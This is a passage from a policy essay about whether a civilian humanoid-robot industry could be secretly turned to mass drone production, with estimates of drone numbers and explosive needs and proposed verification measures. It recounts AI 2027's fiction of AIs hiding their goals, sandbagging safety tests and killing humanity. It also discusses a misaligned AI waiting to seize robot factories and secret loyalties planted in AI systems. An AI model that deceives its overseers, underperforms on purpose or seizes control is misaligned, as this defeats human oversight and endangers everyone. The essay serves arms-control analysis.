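| Deployment patterns | Low while the drones are in crates, high once soldiers have them | High: launchers, bases and crews |
| Conversion speed | Low: probably fast | High: slow, with new equipment to install |

An outsider would find it very hard to tell a robot factory from a future drone factory, but would have a fair chance of noticing one that had begun to make missiles. Robotics is also highly integrated, with uses throughout the economy and a growing number in the armed forces. Together, these put a robot factory with drone potential in the "dead zone", where arms control is least likely to succeed.

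Loading drones with explosive would be easier to spot, because for safety the work needs widely spaced buildings and guarded stores, which satellites can photograph. Wide spacing between buildings raised inspectors' suspicions at Al Hakam. An owner could keep this work at an existing ammunition factory, where it would attract no attention, but the factory would have to expand.

Automation might remove the people who exposed earlier programmes. A reader of Forethought's argument about economic growth predicts that once AI does the work, no people will know the important secrets, and there will be no human spies because nobody can infiltrate a data centre staffed by software. This is a serious point, since Biopreparat's cover lasted until a single director defected, and a factory run by AI might not have a human director.

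People would still build the plant, sell it electricity and supply its explosives, and soldiers would have to receive the weapons. The robots could also leak information. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a 2025 security study of Unitree's G1, describes a machine that continuously sends data to remote servers and could record conversations, floor plans and manufacturing processes. The study focuses on spying by whoever runs those servers, but a rival that hacked a factory's robots would see more than any defector could remember. The AI leader would probably be better than its rivals at both hacking and defending against it, so automation should make concealment easier, though by less than one would expect from the smaller number of human insiders.

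Governments also reveal their intentions when they want many people to act on them. TechSpot (2026) reports that two days after China's humanoid robot games ended in August, the army's newspaper urged researchers to move the technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds. Reuters had reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on the subject. A government could keep such documents secret, but it would then reach fewer of the engineers whose help it needed.

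### Preparing without building anything

AI could do much of the preparation for a conversion through design and simulation alone. It could finish the weapon's design, draw the tools and fixtures, program the robot arms, plan the factory floor and write the orders to suppliers. Much of the drones' flight software could also be trained in simulation. An AI system might produce in hours the thousands of tool drawings that Humber had to wait for in 1937, and the files would leave no trace outside the computers holding them.

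The physical work is harder to speed up. Detroit's engine plants needed 23 months. If design and drawing had taken a third of that time, doing them in advance would still have left about fifteen months. Flexible robots could also shorten the tooling stage. A simulation could test the assembly process, but it would reveal only the faults its designers had thought to include, and might miss a problem like Rolls-Royce's bad castings.

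Forecasts for the whole changeover vary, even among the scenario's co-authors. Astral Codex Ten describes the reasoning that Willow Run went from a request to a bomber an hour in about three years, so superintelligent managers might do something comparable in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of that step. In a comment on Todd's article, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo makes the "wild guess" that even without advanced AI, a wartime effort could increase humanoid production about tenfold a year. He bases this on American combat aircraft production, which he thinks rose roughly tenfold within the first year or two. Such rates are easier to reach from a small base, and by then the government was openly building new plants.

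The conversion also has to be faster than a rival's response. A rival whose AI was nearly as good could keep its own designs and robot programs ready, at little cost and with equal secrecy. The leader's only advantage in speed would then come from what it had stocked or built beforehand, which outsiders might be able to see. If the rival's AI was years behind, or the rival had no robot industry, a quick conversion by the leader would leave the rival with only the weapons it already owned.

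The leader could act even faster through robots it had sold to the rival. They would already be inside the rival's factories, ports and power stations, so the leader would not have to convert a plant or ship anything. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* treats remote control of imported robots as a plausible danger. A hostile update could stop production, damage equipment or block a warehouse. The robots would be far less capable than an army, because they would have no weapons and their owners could cut the power or disconnect them, but the sabotage could delay a response by some weeks.

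### Diverting a tenth of a million robots a month

Suppose a leader making a million robots a month used a tenth of that capacity to make small attack drones for three months. *AI 2027* does not make clear whether its figure of a million a month is for each country or for both together, so assigning all of it to one leader favours the argument.

- The diverted capacity would otherwise have made 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 robots.
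- At 80 kilograms each, Todd's figure, they would have weighed 24,000 tonnes.
- Todd assumes that a car factory converted to robots would produce half as much by weight. The same loss here would leave 12,000 tonnes of drones.
- At 2 kilograms each without explosive, that is 6 million drones.

Counting motors gives a lower figure. If each robot has thirty motors and each drone needs four, the motors for 300,000 robots would supply 2.25 million drones. Even this estimate is generous, because robot joint motors differ from propeller motors and the factory would lose time changing over.

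Either number would matter in a war. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine expects to build ten million drones this year, or 2.5 million in three months. In 2025 it made more than 800,000 successful strikes with drones, about one for every five or six that it built. At that rate, the diverted output would be enough for roughly 400,000 to a million strikes. (Ferguson invests in AI companies, but these are mostly Ukrainian government figures, which have their own reasons to be high.)

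If each drone carried a kilogram of explosive, the leader would need 2,250 to 6,000 tonnes of explosive and millions of fuzes. Workers or machines would have to load 25,000 to 67,000 drones a day to keep up with the factory. The leader would also need a stock of jam-resistant radios, or of chips that let a drone find targets without a radio link. All this would have to be in place before the three months began. Mining could explain some purchases of explosive, but no civilian business needs millions of drone fuzes. A government, unlike a company, could hide part of the stock among its army's ordinary supplies.

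The robots missing from the market would be harder to notice than the cars missing from American showrooms in 1942. An industry that doubles every year grows by about 19 per cent in three months. If it diverted a tenth of its output, its civilian deliveries would dip at first. After three months they would be about 7 per cent higher than before the diversion, and customers would see a growing industry that was slightly behind schedule.

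Three months is also less than many governments would take to notice, decide and respond, so such a diversion could pass the test for a surprise if no one had noticed the stocks. But most small drones fly only tens of kilometres. They could devastate an army across a land border, but the leader would need ships or aircraft to carry them within range of a country across an ocean.

### What AI 2027 hides

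*AI 2027* does not depend on hiding military potential in civilian robotics. Both governments know that the zones make consumer goods, weapons and, above all, more factories. Each country's AI has persuaded its generals that the other side is building terrifying new weapons, and the rest of the world watches the build-up with horror.

In the scenario's darker ending, the two AIs arrange a peace agreement in 2029 and create a joint successor that secretly shares their goals. People know that it could overpower them, but they trust it more each week that it doesn't. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. The AI had hidden its goals and the pathogens, but not the industry, including the drones and the robots that had made people unnecessary to the economy.

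### Rivals with nuclear weapons

A few million drones would not protect the leader from nuclear retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what a country would need to do to disarm a nuclear rival in one strike. It would have to stop the rival launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks expense has been the main obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

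Missile defence has usually been a losing competition, because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops. Pimpale imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. Cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would match the missile's price, but Pimpale's example of a winning defence uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold saving may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending and production makes up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they are now. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives the example of a navigation device for satellites, which can sell for over $100,000 but contain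 only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Cheap robot labour, which the estimate leaves out, would also help.

Orbital missile interceptors would be hard to hide in a civilian robotics industry. Radar satellites have civilian uses, but a country could not plausibly pass off tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit as a commercial project. The rival would see the launches and could build more missiles or put its forces on higher alert. Pimpale notes that the rival would pay more for each new silo than the leader would pay to counter it, so building more missiles might only buy time. A treaty would be hard to reach because the leader would have little to gain from one.

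Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence would let its owner eliminate a rival's nuclear forces, perhaps by using millions of mouse-sized drones to find and sabotage them. A robot industry could make such drones much more discreetly than it could launch satellites. But the drones are hypothetical, and they would have to find and disable nearly every weapon at about the same time, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The leader could not test the plan in full beforehand, so its government would have to trust an AI's prediction that almost no retaliation would get through.

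The leader could use its drones to take a smaller country without first disarming its rival, which would then have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over the loss. Nuclear weapons are much less useful for preventing such an attack than for preventing one on the rival itself, so the drones could decide a regional war even if they did not bring world domination.

### Who would be hiding it?

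A government is best placed to complete a conversion because it has ammunition makers, test ranges, soldiers and the legal power to take over factories. But foreign intelligence services already watch it closely, and its plans usually involve many ministries and contractors.

A company that led in AI would have to deceive its own government as well as foreign ones. Forethought expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, and thinks it might lobby hard or make officials dependent on its services. But the government would have strong reasons to step in as soon as the company's industry could be converted into military power. The company would also need explosives and fuzes, which governments license and track, so acquiring thousands of tonnes of explosive would bring government action well before the company had an army.

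People inside a company might find it easier to take control of the state's weapons than to make their own in secret. They would not need a hidden factory, because the state would already have paid for the weapons and guarded them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that such insiders could build secret loyalties into AI systems. Those systems might pass the loyalties on to later ones, including some used by the military. Testers would struggle to find these loyalties, especially if the company's technology was well ahead of theirs.

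A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could have plans that no human knew about. It would still need people to mine, build and repair things until robots could replace them, and the speaker in Asterisk thinks suitable robots are a long way off. The AI would therefore have a reason to encourage a legitimate civilian robot industry and wait. The factories would really serve customers until the AI took control of them, so it would not have to falsify accounts or hide a building.

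But an AI's owner can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a government cabinet. In the scenario, researchers become suspicious because adding random noise to their most advanced model improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. Tests for deceptive thoughts also keep coming back positive, though they also give false alarms. A whistleblower passes a memo about this to the *New York Times*. The company's oversight committee still votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The scenario is fictional, but Britain and France responded similarly to news of German rearmament in the 1920s.

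### Unknown, unprovable or lawful

Nobody could hide a robot industry of this size, since its customers would have the robots. But the leader could hide some preparations, such as weapon designs, combat software and perhaps a modest stock of fuzes. With these ready, a known factory could switch to making weapons much faster than rivals expected.

Rivals would much more plausibly know about the industry but be unable to prove its purpose. The industry would make real profits, its machines would suit both civilian and military use, and the leader might not yet have decided on any military use. Rivals would be in much the same position as China is with Japan's plutonium, except that inspectors have no standard measure of how many robots would be cause for concern. A rival that found combat software for a factory's robots would have better evidence, but the leader could call it research or contingency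 planning.

The claim that the industry would be suspected but lawful already holds on a small scale. No treaty limits how many robots a country may build or forbids it to keep drone designs on file. A rival might still attack, but it would have no legal complaint until the leader used the weapons or broke some other agreement.

### What could reduce the risk

Several measures would make a conversion slower or easier to see. They differ a good deal in what they would expose.

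| Measure | What it could reveal or slow | What it would cost in secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring robot and component factories | Output beyond civilian demand | Customers, expansion plans and a list of targets |
| Limits on explosives, fuzes and missile seekers | Stocks that a conversion needs | The size of the armed forces' reserves |
| Checks on robot software | Combat functions and unapproved updates | Code that rivals could copy or attack |
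| Satellites and monitoring of power use | Factories that nobody declared | Little that rivals do not already collect |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, as an early warning of automation. Inspectors would see financial data that is normally private and occasionally visit a factory. This would show rivals how fast an industry was growing, which might reassure them if the growth matched sales, but it would not show what the owner planned to do next. According to the paper, inspecting military factories would also be technically feasible within two to four years, though political resistance and privacy would likely be the main obstacles. The paper adds that inspectors might not know what to look for if AI had invented new kinds of weapon.

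Declarations work only if inspectors can find the factories that a government leaves out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for finding hidden AI chips. Six would use satellites, five would monitor power consumption and five would protect whistleblowers. Satellites and power monitoring would work at least as well on a large robot factory, which also needs lorries and raw materials. Protecting whistleblowers would be most useful early on, while factories still employed people.

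Limits on weapon-specific inputs look like the best bargain. Even a flexible robot factory needs explosives and fuzes to arm its drones, and inspectors could count those without entering the factory. In the diversion example, a leader held to 500 tonnes of spare explosive could have armed only half a million drones, however many its factories produced. But armies keep such stocks for good reasons, and may be as unwilling to reveal a shortage as Britain's Admiralty was in 1932. A limit would be easier to enforce on companies, because governments already regulate who may hold explosives. However, it would not prevent sabotage by exported robots or limit weapons that need no explosive.

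Software is the hardest part to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI systems have no physical signature like the neutrons that inspectors measured to tell Soviet missiles apart. A robot's owner could also replace its code soon after an inspector had read it. Reading the code would show a rival how to copy or hijack the robot. Ferguson expects major powers to refuse such inspections for that reason, and doubts they would believe the results anyway.

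A narrower check might give rivals some warning and time to respond. Robots could accept only updates that an outside body had logged, and the log could hold a digital fingerprint of each version without revealing the code. If at most 5 per cent of the robots could take a new version each week, a complete changeover would take at least twenty weeks, but urgent security repairs would also be delayed. The limit would have to be built into the hardware, because an owner could otherwise remove it with an update. RethinkX also wants safeguards in robots from the start. RAND cautions that no straightforward regulation would limit dangerous combinations of abilities without hindering innovation.

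Manufacturers have also made promises. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other firms signed an open letter calling for rules against arming general-purpose robots. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) welcomes such efforts but calls them very narrow. Outsiders can hold the companies to these promises, which the companies can make without revealing secrets. But the letter does not bind their customers, and it would not stop a government with the legal power to take over the company.

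A country can refuse to buy a rival's robots so that the rival can't control them remotely. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* warns that doing this before good domestic robots exist would make automation more expensive for the companies that need it. The country would then be slower to build an industry of its own, and would have less of it to convert to making weapons if its rival converted its own.
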